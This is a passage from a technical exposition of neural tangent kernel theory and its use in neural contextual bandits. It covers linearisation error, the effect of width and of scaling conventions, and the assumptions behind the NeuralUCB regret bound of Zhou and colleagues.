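where $k_t$ is the empirical kernel at the current weights $\theta_t$. The equation is exact but hard to use, because $k_t$ changes as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that if the hidden layers grow without limit, one after another, $k_t$ stays at $k_\infty$ throughout any fixed stretch of training on squared error. The equation then becomes linear. Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue $\mu$, the training error shrinks like $e^{-\mu t}$, so a network learns some patterns in the data much faster than others. Their proof needs a twice-differentiable $\sigma$, which rules out $\max\{z,0\}$, though they doubted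 that the condition was necessary. Later proofs, including those that Zhou and colleagues rely on, cover that function.

A year later, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* restated the result in terms of weights. If a wide network and its own Taylor expansion both train by gradient descent with a small enough step size, their predictions stay close throughout. The expansion is a linear regression, so its end point has a formula. Without a penalty, and writing $f_0$ for the list of starting outputs at the training inputs, the prediction at $x$ ends at

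$$f(x;\theta_0)+k_x^\top K^{-1}(r-f_0).$$

With the penalty $\lambda$, $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$ replaces $K^{-1}$. That is the kernel form of ridge regression, applied to the rewards minus the starting outputs.

The restatement holds for either kernel, but the empirical one describes a given network better. In an experiment with five hidden layers of width 2048 and 256 training images, it predicted training more accurately than $k_\infty$. In the same paper's analysis, the empirical kernel starts at a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ from its limit, and in its measurements, training moves the kernel by only about $1/m$. A bonus computed from the actual network's gradients uses the empirical kernel automatically.

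Liu and colleagues point out that the tangent kernel is constant in the weights if and only if the model is linear in them. So if a network's kernel has changed noticeably during training, the linear approximation has failed to the same extent.

### Last-layer activations and random features

Many practical methods, such as NeuralLinear for bandits (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018), fit a linear model to the activations of the last hidden layer. In the one-hidden-layer network these activations are, up to the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the $v$-half of $g(x)$, so they leave out the effect of changing the hidden weights. In the four-neuron example they account for 1.25 of $k(1,1)=1.75$. The network of width 1000 has 1,000 last-layer activations and 1,021,000 gradient features.

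A linear model on the last layer has the advantage of needing no Taylor expansion, because the network is exactly linear in its output weights. It also has a cleaner Bayesian interpretation. According to *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, if only the last layer of a very wide network is trained, the networks obtained from different random initialisations are draws from a Gaussian-process posterior. If all the layers are trained, the final predictions are still Gaussian across initialisations, but they are not draws from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

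NeuralLinear takes its features from the activations of a trained network, so they have adapted to the data. Gradient features are computed at the random initialisation $\theta_0$, before any training. They resemble the features in the older random-features method, which draws a set of random functions, freezes them and fits a linear combination. The linearised network is a random-features model whose features are gradients, whereas the usual version has a frozen random hidden layer and trains only the output weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) splits the kernel of a two-layer network into a part from the output weights and a part from the hidden weights, and the usual random-features model has only the first. The second part makes the kernel richer, but the features still do not adapt to the data. The monograph treats the theory as a reference case because the theory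 cannot describe a network that improves by forming new internal representations.

### Two scaling conventions

Papers on this subject write the same network in two ways. In the NTK convention, weights start at about size 1 and each sum over $m$ neurons carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$, as in the small example above. Zhou and colleagues instead start the weights at about size $1/\sqrt m$ and multiply the final output by $\sqrt m$. With $\sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}$, which satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for positive $c$, dividing every weight by $\sqrt m$ turns the first network into the second without changing its output. Other quantities do change:

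| Quantity | Factor $1/\sqrt m$, weights of size 1 | Factor $\sqrt m$, weights of size $1/\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from $\theta_0$ | $D$ | $D/\sqrt m$ |
| Gradient with respect to the weights | $g$ | $\sqrt m\,g$ |
| Kernel | $k$ | $m\,k$ |
| Penalty on the squared distance | $\lambda$ | $m\lambda$ |
| Equivalent step size | $\eta$ | $\eta/m$ |

The product $g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$ is the same in both conventions, and so are the predictions and bonuses. The difference in scaling explains the factor $m$ in the training penalty that Zhou and colleagues use, and the $1/m$ in their design matrix, which sums $gg^\top/m$. The ridge regression formulas apply in their convention if $g(x)$ is the gradient divided by $\sqrt m$ and $\theta^*$ is the displacement multiplied by $\sqrt m$.

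The length of a weight displacement depends on the convention. With $m=1000$, a displacement of length 1 in the NTK convention has length about 0.03 in the other, for the same network. Even within the NTK convention, "the weights barely move" can refer to each weight or to the whole displacement. Liu and colleagues note that in a one-hidden-layer network each weight moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as the network widens, but the length of the whole displacement does not. That length cannot vanish, because the output has to change by a fixed amount and the gradient has bounded length.

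Practitioners mostly use a third form, the standard parameterisation, with small initial weights and no extra factor. *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization* (2020) points out that its tangent kernel grows without bound as the width increases. The NTK convention keeps the kernel finite but loses some features of real networks, such as the effect of relative layer widths on training. Kernel values and step sizes from a theory paper therefore need converting, weight matrix by weight matrix, before use in code with the standard parameterisation.

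### Making the starting output zero

The offset $f(x;\theta_0)$ does not shrink with width. For very wide networks it is a random draw from a Gaussian process, with values of order 1, and training corrects it only where the data constrain the function. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that, in the kernel regime, the trained network equals the network trained from zero initial output plus the part of the random offset that training did not remove. If the linearised four-neuron network trains only on $x=1$, it predicts 0.5 at $x=-1$ however long it trains. For a learner choosing among options, this would be an arbitrary reward estimate for an option it has never tried.

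The remedy is to build the network from two copies with identical starting weights and subtract one from the other:

$$f(x;\theta)=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\big(f_1(x;\theta_1)-f_1(x;\theta_2)\big),\qquad\theta_1=\theta_2\ \text{at the start}.$$

The output is then zero for every input. The gradient is $(g_1,-g_1)/\sqrt2$, so its inner products, and hence the kernel, are the same as for a single copy. The copies' parameters diverge as soon as training begins, because their gradients have opposite signs.

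Zhou and colleagues build the copies into the weight matrices, with two identical blocks on the diagonal and opposite signs in the last layer. Each block takes half of the input, so the outputs cancel only if the two halves of $x$ are equal. They make the halves equal by replacing every feature vector $x$ with $(x,x)/\sqrt2$, which doubles the input dimension.

The trick matters a great deal in theory. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) proved in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* that, with an ordinary random start, the squared error of a very wide network on new inputs shrinks no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ with $n$ examples, even if the target function is smooth. With $d=20$, halving the error would take about 200 times as much data. Real networks start from non-zero outputs and often learn much faster than that, so the result is also evidence that kernel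 theory does not describe them well, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### Every reward function is linear on finitely many inputs

The linear reward model requires a $\theta^*$ with $h(x)=g(x)^\top\theta^*$, and nothing so far guarantees that one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that it does, for any reward function $h$, on the inputs that the learner will face. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be all the feature vectors on offer over the $T$ rounds, chosen or not, let the rows of $G$ be their gradients in the NTK convention, and let $h$ also stand for the list of their $n$ expected rewards. If the kernel matrix $K=GG^\top$ is invertible, set

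$$\theta^*=G^\top K^{-1}h.$$

Then $G\theta^*=KK^{-1}h=h$, so the linear model matches $h$ exactly at all $n$ inputs. The squared length of $\theta^*$ is $h^\top K^{-1}h$, and no shorter vector satisfies $G\theta=h$.

The proof uses only linear algebra. If $K$ is invertible, the $n$ gradient vectors are linearly independent, and $n$ independent equations in more than $n$ unknowns always have a solution. To show that $K$ is invertible, Zhou and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the infinite-width kernel matrix $K_\infty$ is positive, which holds if no two feature vectors are parallel. They then take the network wide enough for $K$ to be within $\lambda_0/2$ of $K_\infty$. This gives $\|\theta^*\|\le\sqrt{2h^\top K_\infty^{-1}h}$, where the factor of 2 comes from replacing $K$ with $K_\infty$.

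The width required by the lemma is of order $n^4L^6/\lambda_0^4$, up to a logarithm. For 10,000 rounds with four options, $n=40{,}000$ and $n^4$ alone is about $2.6\times10^{18}$. A much smaller width would probably be enough, but the network must have at least $n$ weights for the $n$ gradient vectors to be linearly independent. The paper's simulations of this size used a network of width 20 with 420 weights, so the lemma does not apply to them.

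The small network shows that the lemma can fail and that, even when it holds, it does not guarantee accurate predictions at other inputs. The gradients at 1 and 2 are parallel, so the kernel matrix for those two inputs is singular, and the linear model can fit the rewards only if the reward at 2 is twice the reward at 1. For the inputs 1 and −1, the matrix is $1.75$ times the identity, so the model can fit any pair of rewards. With $h(1)=0.10$ and $h(-1)=0.05$, it predicts 0.20 at $x=2$, whatever the true reward there. A wider network with a different $\sigma$ could fit all three inputs, but with a different $\theta^*$. The lemma's $\theta^*$ depends on the full list of inputs, including those the learner has not seen yet, so Zhou and colleagues treat it as a tool for the analysis and not as the true parameter of the reward function.

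The argument does not require $h$ to be smooth or predictable. It holds even if a coin flip decides each expected reward, but then $\theta^*$ may have to be long. Take two inputs whose gradients have length 1 and inner product 0.99. The shortest $\theta^*$ has length 1.00 if both rewards are 1, but 7.1 if the rewards are 1 and 0, because the linear model must then produce very different outputs from nearly identical gradients. A longer $\theta^*$ requires a larger $S$, which widens the confidence set. If $h$ belongs to the space of functions that the infinite-width kernel generates, its norm in that space bounds $\sqrt{h^\top K_\infty^{-1}h}$ for any number of inputs. For other functions, the required $S$ can keep growing with the number of rounds.

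## When the linear approximation holds: width, distance and the Hessian

The linear model in the gradient features and the network itself give slightly different predictions once the weights leave $\theta_0$. If the output is twice differentiable in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives the difference exactly. For some point $\tilde\theta$ on the line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$,

$$f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+g(x)^\top(\theta-\theta_0)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H(x;\tilde\theta)\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

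Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to every pair of weights. Its spectral norm $\|H\|$ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. If the weights lie within a distance $R$ of $\theta_0$, and $\|H\|\le\varepsilon$ throughout that ball, then the error of the linear approximation is at most

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon R^2.$$

The same $\varepsilon$ limits how much the features can change, because the gradient at $\theta$ differs from $g(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon R$. The approximation therefore needs a small Hessian, a short distance, or a combination of the two. Distances are in the NTK convention, with initial weights of size 1.

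### One hidden layer

In the one-hidden-layer network of Liu and colleagues, $f(x;\theta)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_i v_i\,\sigma(w_ix)$, only the hidden weights $w_i$ train, and $v_i=\pm1$. Each $w_i$ appears in a single term of the sum, so the second derivative with respect to two different weights is zero. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries

$$H_{ii}=\frac1{\sqrt m}\,v_i\,\sigma''(w_ix)\,x^2,$$

and the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. For $\sigma=\tanh$, the second derivative never exceeds $4/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.77$ in size. With inputs of size at most 1, this gives $\|H\|\le0.77/\sqrt m$ at every setting of the weights.

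The gradient does not shrink in this way. Its squared length, $k(x,x)=\frac1m\sum_i x^2\sigma'(w_ix)^2$, settles at a fixed value as $m$ grows. For $\tanh$ at $x=1$ with standard normal weights, that value is about 0.46, so the gradient has length 0.68 at any large width. The bound on the error is $0.385\,R^2/\sqrt m$:

| Distance $R$ | $m=100$ | $m=10{,}000$ | $m=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
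| 1 | 0.0385 | 0.00385 | 0.000385 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 0.385 | 0.0385 |

A displacement of length 1 along the gradient changes the output by about 0.68, so with 100 neurons the linearisation error is at most about 6% of the change. Keeping the same bound on the absolute error at ten times the distance requires 10,000 times the width.

The gradient and the Hessian scale differently with width because they depend on different norms of the same vector, which lists each neuron's influence on the output. In this network every influence is $1/\sqrt m$. The gradient norm depends on the vector's Euclidean length, which is 1, while the Hessian norm depends on its largest entry, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. Moving one weight a long way exposes the full curvature of its neuron, but that neuron contributes very little to the output. As $m$ grows, the Hessian norm therefore shrinks relative to the gradient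 norm, which Liu and colleagues call the transition to linearity.

The bound is for the worst direction, and training usually moves the weights in a direction where the error is smaller. Gradient descent moves the weights along combinations of gradients, so the shift in $w_i$ is $v_i$ times some number of order $1/\sqrt m$. Squaring the shift removes the sign $v_i$, but the Hessian entry still contains it, so the second-order error is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs. Most of these terms cancel, leaving an error of order $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. The same cancellation affects the kernel. This is consistent with *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, which measured that training moves the kernel by only about $1/m$.

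### Small steps, fixed distance

As the network widens, the change in each weight shrinks towards zero but the total displacement does not, so small individual changes do not by themselves explain the linearity. In the $\tanh$ network the gradient's norm is at most 1, so raising the output from 0 to 0.5 takes a displacement of length at least 0.5, whatever the width. If a displacement of 0.5 is spread evenly, each weight moves by 0.05 with 100 neurons and by 0.005 with 10,000.

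Liu and colleagues point out that small changes in individual parameters cannot explain the linearity, because the remainder depends on the length of the whole displacement. As the network widens, that length stays the same and the curvature over it shrinks.

### Deep networks

The same scaling holds for deep networks. Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability over the random starting weights, the Hessian norm is of order $1/\sqrt m$ up to logarithms throughout a ball of radius $R$ around $\theta_0$. The conditions are:

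- The output layer is linear, meaning that the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden activations with nothing applied afterwards.
- Every hidden layer has width at least $m$.
- The activation function $\sigma$ has bounded first and second derivatives, as $\tanh$ does.
- The depth and the radius $R$ stay fixed while $m$ grows.

The theorem also covers convolutional networks, whose width is the number of channels, and residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output.

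The proof bounds the Hessian by a product. One factor is again the largest influence of any single hidden neuron on the output, which is about $1/\sqrt m$ in every layer. The other factors do not grow with width, but they grow quickly with depth. The leading constant contains the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a change in its input, raised to twice the number of hidden layers. In the NTK convention, a random square weight matrix magnifies some inputs by about 2, so with ten hidden layers the constant is at least $2^{20}$, about a million. Since the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt m$, offsetting this constant would take $10^{12}$ times the width. The true Hessian may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem guarantees very little for deep networks of practical width.

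### Two wide networks that stay non-linear

Suppose the news site passes the output through the logistic function $\phi(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that predicted click rates lie between 0 and 1. The Hessian of the new output $\phi(f)$ is

$$\phi''(f)\,gg^\top+\phi'(f)\,H,$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of $f$. The second term vanishes as the network widens. The first has norm $|\phi''(f)|\,\|g\|^2$, which does not depend on the width.

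A nonlinear output function $\phi$ can make the linear approximation very inaccurate, even at infinite width. If $f$ starts at 0, the predicted click rate $\phi(f)$ starts at 0.5. To predict a rate of 0.05, $f$ has to fall to $-2.94$. The slope of $\phi$ at 0 is 0.25, so the linear approximation gives a negative click rate for the same weights, $0.5-0.25\times2.94=-0.24$. The slope of $\phi$ also falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, which reduces the kernel value of that input with itself to under 4% of its initial value. Since $f$ is still nearly linear in the weights, one can linearise $f$ and keep $\phi$ exact, as generalised linear bandit methods do with a known output function.

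Liu and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, from 30 to a million neurons wide, on 60 points in three classes. They compared the kernel of the network's raw output with the kernel after a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Both outputs came from the same weights throughout training. As the width grew, the raw output's kernel became nearly constant during training, while the softmax kernel changed substantially at every width. How far the weights move therefore does not determine whether the kernel stays constant.

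Liu and colleagues proved that if the slope of $\phi$ stays away from zero, gradient descent on a wide enough network still drives the squared training error to zero exponentially fast. This requires the kernel to stay well conditioned during training, but not to stay constant. Fast convergence to a perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the linear model's error bars are valid.

Their other counterexample has a linear output but a narrow layer in the middle. If that layer is a single neuron with value $b$ in an otherwise wide network, the output depends on the input only through $b$. In the case Liu and colleagues analyse, the other hidden layers use $\sigma(z)=z^2/2$, so the output is $cb^2$, where $c$ is random with a standard deviation of about 0.87 at any width. Widening the other layers neither shrinks the change in $b$ needed to change the output by a given amount nor flattens the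 parabola.

In one experiment with three hidden layers, two had 10,000 neurons each and the third had between 3 and 1,000. The relative change of the kernel during training was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the narrow layer's width. By this measure, a network that first compresses its input to 32 numbers behaves like one of width 32, however wide its later layers are.

### Linearity without width

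The linear approximation can also hold for a model that isn't wide. Suppose the one-weight model $f(\theta)=\alpha(\theta^2-1)$ starts at $\theta_0=1$, where its output is 0, and is trained to output 0.5. The linear approximation is $2\alpha(\theta-1)$, which reaches 0.5 at $\theta=1+0.25/\alpha$. The true output there is $0.5+0.0625/\alpha$, so the error is 0.0625 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.000625 for $\alpha=100$. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ makes it more sensitive to the weight, so the weight moves only $1/\alpha$ as far and the curvature causes less error.

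Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave this effect its name and a general criterion. To change the output by $\Delta$, the weights have to move by about $\Delta/\|g\|$. Over that distance the remainder is at most $\frac12\|H\|\Delta^2/\|g\|^2$, which as a fraction of $\Delta$ is half of

$$\kappa=\Delta\,\frac{\|H\|}{\|g\|^2}.$$

Training is lazy when $\kappa$ is much smaller than 1. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies $\|H\|$ by $\alpha$ and $\|g\|^2$ by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$ if the starting output is zero or close to it. Otherwise $\Delta$ also grows with $\alpha$, because the starting output is magnified too. For a starting output at or near zero, Chizat and colleagues proved that over any fixed training time the weights move by at most order $1/\alpha$ and the outputs stay within order $1/\alpha$ of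 the linear model's.

Increasing the width also reduces $\kappa$, but without rescaling the output. In the $\tanh$ network, $\|H\|/\|g\|^2$ is at most about $1.7/\sqrt m$, while $\Delta$ stays of order 1. Liu and colleagues stress the difference between widening the network and rescaling its output. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the targets by $\alpha$ and leaving the model unchanged, which neither ordinary practice nor the original NTK theory does. In the $\tanh$ network with zero starting output, a tenfold rescaling reduces the error bound as much as a hundredfold increase in width. Rescaling does this by shortening the distance the weights have to move, whereas width makes the function closer to linear over the same distance.

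Increasing the width $m$ does not by itself make the linear approximation accurate. If the sum over neurons is scaled by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, the Hessian norm and the squared length of the gradient both fall like $1/m$, so their ratio stays fixed. Chizat and colleagues point out that such networks approach a different limit, known as the mean-field limit, in which the neurons still move appreciably during training. In their image-classification tests, standard networks lost much of their accuracy when rescaled to train lazily, that is, close to their linearisation.

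### Networks with ReLU

Most of the bandit theory uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit) activation $\sigma(z)=\max\{z,0\}$, whose second derivative is zero except at $z=0$, where it does not exist. In the network where only the hidden weights are trained, the Hessian is therefore zero almost everywhere. Setting it to zero in the remainder formula would wrongly suggest that the linear approximation is exact. The error comes from neurons that switch on or off between $\theta_0$ and $\theta$.

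The one-hidden-layer network at $x=1$ is simple enough to work out the damage. If $w_i$ moves by $u_i$ and crosses zero on the way, the linear approximation is wrong by $v_i(|u_i|-|w_i|)/\sqrt m$ for that neuron. If $w_i$ does not change sign, the approximation is exact. Neurons that start near zero are cheap to switch, and a wide network has many of them. The most harmful displacement of length $R$ therefore picks the neurons closest to zero among those with the same sign of $v_i$, and moves them all by the same amount. Optimising that amount gives an error of about

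$$0.44\,\frac{R^{4/3}}{m^{1/6}}.$$

At $R=1$ this is 0.20 for 100 neurons and 0.094 for 10,000. In the wider network, the harmful displacement moves about 160 neurons by 0.08 each and does not move the others. Reducing the error tenfold requires a network a million times wider, compared with a hundred times wider for $\tanh$.

For deep networks, Zhou and colleagues use an earlier bound with the same dependence on $R$ and $m$, with extra factors of $L^3$, $\sqrt{\log m}$ and a constant. A companion bound limits the relative change of the gradient to order $R^{1/3}/m^{1/6}$, with the same extra factors. This change also falls slowly with width. In the one-hidden-layer network, a displacement of length 1 can switch about 580 of 10,000 neurons, which changes the gradient by about a third of its length. The rate $m^{-1/6}$ recurs throughout Zhou and colleagues' regret analysis.

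The typical error is again much smaller than the worst case. A displacement of length $R$ along the gradient moves every active neuron slightly, and few cross zero. At $x=1$ the error is about $0.2\,R^2/\sqrt m$, or 0.002 for 10,000 neurons at $R=1$. The proofs use the worst-case figure because their bound has to hold for all weights in the ball, including ones that training would never reach.

### What smoother activations gain

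Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits*, study the activation functions $\sigma_s(z)=\max\{z,0\}^s$. ReLU is the case $s=1$. For $s=2$ the slope is continuous and the second derivative is bounded, and larger $s$ gives smoother functions. Salgia et al. prove that a wide enough trained network with any of these activations approximates kernel ridge regression with its infinite-width kernel as closely as desired.

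From this they derive an error bar. With $t$ examples, the gap between the true reward $h(x)$ and the trained network's prediction is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{C\,t}{\lambda m}+\beta_t\sqrt{g(x)^\top Z_t^{-1}g(x)},$$

where the multiplier $\beta_t$ includes a width term of order $\sqrt{t^3/(\lambda m)}$. The errors due to finite width thus shrink like $1/m$ and $1/\sqrt m$ instead of $m^{-1/6}$. Salgia and colleagues state this for ReLU as well, so the faster rate is not a reward for smoothness alone. The error bar also requires inputs that are independent of the noise, so it does not apply directly to the data of a learner that picks options on the basis of past rewards.

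Smoother activations improve the regret bound because their kernels have fewer directions to explore. The bound grows like $T$ to the power $(2d+2s-3)/(2d+4s-4)$, up to logarithms. With $d=20$, the exponent is 0.975 for ReLU ($s=1$), barely better than the linear regret of never learning. It falls to 0.93 for $s=2$ and 0.75 for $s=10$, and approaches 1/2 as $s$ grows. But the theorem assumes that the reward function belongs to the space the kernel generates, and smoother kernels generate smaller spaces. If click rates jump when a reader crosses some threshold, the true function may lie outside a smooth kernel's space.

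### Why training stays inside the ball

All these bounds hold inside a ball around $\theta_0$, and whether the weights stay there depends on training. In the standard proof, the training error falls steadily if the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays away from zero, which it does if the weights stay near $\theta_0$. The weights stay near $\theta_0$ if the training error falls fast enough that little is left to correct. Zhao warns that this reasoning "is circular unless handled carefully", and gives a careful version of the proof.

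Suppose that training minimises half the sum of squared errors in very small steps, without a penalty. Let $e_t$ be the list of training errors at time $t$, and suppose that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix stay between $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ up to that time. The errors then shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\mu_{\min}t}$. The weights move at a speed of at most $\sqrt{\mu_{\max}}\,\|e_t\|$, so adding up the speed over time gives

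$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|\le\frac{\sqrt{\mu_{\max}}}{\mu_{\min}}\,\|e_0\|.$$

This limit does not grow with the width, so we can fix a radius $R$ larger than the limit and then make the network wide enough that the eigenvalues stay between $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\max}$ throughout the ball of radius $R$. If the weights ever reached distance $R$, they would have stayed inside the ball until the first time they did, so the limit would apply up to that time. Their distance would then be smaller than $R$, which is a contradiction, so the weights never reach distance $R$.

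The argument is not circular, because it uses closeness at earlier times to establish closeness at the current time, as in a proof by induction. The distance starts at zero, and the weights move continuously, so they cannot leave the ball without crossing its boundary.

The argument works for the $\tanh$ network with 10,000 neurons and one training example. Let the input be 1, the target 0.5 and the starting output 0, and take $R=1$. Inside that ball the length of the gradient can change by at most 0.0077, so it stays between 0.673 and 0.690. Its square, the only entry of the kernel matrix, stays above 0.45. The weights can then move a distance of at most about $0.69\times0.5/0.45\approx0.76$, which is less than $R$. With 25 neurons the gradient can change twenty times as much, and the limit for $R=1$ is 1.5, which is greater than $R$. Larger and smaller radii fail too. The weights of the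 small network may still stay close to their starting values, but this argument does not prove it.

With more examples, the upper bound on the distance depends mainly on $\mu_{\min}$. If two inputs have nearly parallel gradients, $\mu_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound becomes very large.

The ridge penalty limits how far the weights move from initialisation. If the starting output is zero and no reward exceeds 1 in size, the penalised loss after $t$ rounds of data starts at no more than $t/2$, and training in very small steps never increases it. The penalty alone contributes $\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$, so the distance is at most $\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ at any width, with no condition on the kernel. But real gradient descent takes finite steps that could overshoot. A confidence set also needs the trained weights to end up close to the ridge estimate, which a bound on the distance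 doesn't guarantee.

Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the network with a companion that starts at the same weights and takes steps of the same size, but keeps its gradient features frozen. The companion is plain ridge regression and never goes further than $\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ from $\theta_0$. Their proof gives the network a ball of twice that radius and proceeds step by step:

1. Assume that every step so far has stayed inside the ball. The gradients have then changed little and the Taylor error is small, so the next step adds only a little to the gap between the network and its companion.
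2. The penalty also shrinks the existing gap by a fixed proportion at each step. The gap therefore never grows beyond a limit, and relative to the radius of the ball this limit falls like $m^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms.
3. If the network is wide enough, the gap is at most $\sqrt{t/\lambda}$. Adding the companion's own distance puts the next step inside the ball as well.

In this version the penalty, rather than $\mu_{\min}$, keeps the weights close to initialisation, even when some inputs are nearly identical. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent with a step size that shrinks as the dataset grows.

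The radius makes the required width very large. After 10,000 rounds with $\lambda=1$, the companion may be as far as 100 from $\theta_0$. At that distance, the one-hidden-layer $\tanh$ network needs about 1.5 billion neurons to keep its error bound below 0.1. The worst-case formula for ReLU gives about $7\times10^{19}$ neurons, and the width in the bandit theorem also grows as a high power of the number of rounds.

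## From the linearised network to a confidence set: NeuralUCB and NeuralTS

Zhou and colleagues call their algorithm NeuralUCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound, the top end of an option's interval. The learner trains an actual network, uses its output as the prediction, and adds the ridge-regression bonus computed from its gradients. This procedure is not exactly linear, so the guarantee relies on a proof that, if the network is wide enough, the procedure hardly differs from ridge regression on the gradients at $\theta_0$, for which the confidence set has been proved valid.

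The formulas below use the NTK convention, so the factors of $m$ in the original paper disappear. The gradient at weights $\theta$ is $g(x;\theta)$. As before, $g(x)$ is the gradient at $\theta_0$, and $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta_t$ are displacements from $\theta_0$.

### One round of NeuralUCB

Before the first round, the learner draws $\theta_0$ using the two-copy construction that makes every initial output zero, and sets $Z_0=\lambda I$. The user must supply the number of rounds $T$, the noise level $\nu$, the norm bound $S$, the penalty $\lambda$, the failure probability $\delta$, the network's width and depth, the step size $\eta$, and the number $J$ of gradient steps.

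**The score.** In round $t$ the learner computes, for each option,

$$U_{t,a}=f(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})+\gamma_{t-1}\sqrt{g(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})^\top Z_{t-1}^{-1}\,g(x_{t,a};\theta_{t-1})}$$

and picks the option with the highest score. Both the prediction and the gradient come from the current weights $\theta_{t-1}$.

**The design matrix.** After seeing the reward, the learner adds the chosen option's gradient:

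$$Z_t=Z_{t-1}+g(x_{t,a_t};\theta_{t-1})\,g(x_{t,a_t};\theta_{t-1})^\top.$$

It never revises the older terms, so after 1,000 rounds $Z_t$ can contain gradients from 1,000 different settings of the weights. The kernel formula avoids the four-terabyte matrix of the 1,021,000-weight network, but to use it the learner would have to store every old gradient, about 41 gigabytes for 10,000 rounds. If all the gradients came from $\theta_0$, the learner could store the inputs instead and recompute the gradients when needed.

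**Retraining.** In each round, the learner restarts from $\theta_0$, not from the previous round's weights, and takes $J$ gradient steps on all the data so far, with the penalty on the distance from $\theta_0$. The restart matches the proof, which compares the network with a linear model that also starts at $\theta_0$. If the network were linear, the starting point would not affect the end point, because the penalised loss would have a single minimum.

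**The radius.** Finally the learner computes $\gamma_t$, which is the ridge radius plus several corrections for the network's not being linear.

### NeuralUCB_0, the exact linear version

Zhou and colleagues also describe NeuralUCB$_0$, a variant that does not train the network. It computes $g(x)$ at the random starting weights and runs linear ridge regression on these vectors, using the unmodified ridge radius. Because the variant does not use the network's output, it does not need the two-copy construction and uses ordinary random weights.

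The four-neuron network from the earlier examples is small enough to compare the two algorithms by hand. Take two copies of it, so that the starting output is zero, set $\lambda=1$, and suppose the learner has seen one reward of 1, at $x=1$. If training runs until it converges, the predictions and unscaled bonuses for the next round are:

| $x$ | Prediction, NeuralUCB$_0$ | Prediction, NeuralUCB | Bonus, NeuralUCB$_0$ | Bonus, NeuralUCB |
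|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| 2 | 1.273 | 1.287 | 1.595 | 1.656 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 1.323 | 1.323 |

The trained network predicts a slightly higher value than the linear model because the linear model drops the products of weight changes, which increase the output here. The gradient at $x=1$ has also grown during training, which raises the bonus. The differences are small after one reward, even with four neurons per copy, but they grow as the weights move further.

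Zhou and colleagues expected NeuralUCB to outperform NeuralUCB$_0$ in practice, and it did in their experiments. Their theorem cannot explain this advantage, because its proof shows that the two algorithms nearly coincide under the theorem's conditions. If the trained network does much better than the frozen features, it is probably operating outside those conditions.

### The regret theorem

The theorem has five groups of assumptions.

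- **Rewards.** The reward is $h(x)$ plus noise, with $0\le h(x)\le1$ and $\nu$-sub-Gaussian noise. Zhou and colleagues condition the noise only on the past inputs, but the ridge theorem they invoke needs the stronger form, conditional on everything up to and including the current choice. The proof also treats the observed rewards as at most 1 in size. Clicks satisfy this. Gaussian noise does not, although the list of $t$ rewards would still have length of order $\sqrt t$ with high probability, so a repair should change only constants and logarithms.
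- **Inputs.** Every feature vector has length 1 and two identical halves, which the doubling trick arranges.
- **An invertible kernel matrix.** The infinite-width kernel matrix $K_\infty$ over all $n$ feature vectors on offer (rounds times options) has smallest eigenvalue at least $\lambda_0>0$. If the site offers the same article to two readers with identical features, two rows coincide and the assumption fails. Listing each distinct vector once would fix that case. Near-duplicates are more troublesome, because they make $\lambda_0$ tiny and the required width grows like $1/\lambda_0^4$.
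- **A known norm bound.** The user supplies some $S\ge\sqrt{2h^\top K_\infty^{-1}h}$ and a penalty $\lambda\ge\max\{1,S^{-2}\}$. The right-hand side depends on the unknown rewards of every option, including options nobody has offered yet. A user who guesses too low loses the guarantee, and the algorithm gives no warning.
- **Width and training.** The width is at least some polynomial in $T$, $L$, the number of options, $1/\lambda$, $1/\lambda_0$, $1/S$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The step size is of order $1/(TL+\lambda)$.

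Write $D=\log\det(I+K_\infty/\lambda)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T\le3\sqrt{T(D+2)}\,\Big[\nu\sqrt{D+2+2\log\tfrac1\delta}+2\sqrt\lambda\,S+(\lambda+CTL)\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{TL}\Big)^{J/2}\sqrt{\frac T\lambda}\,\Big]+1 .$$

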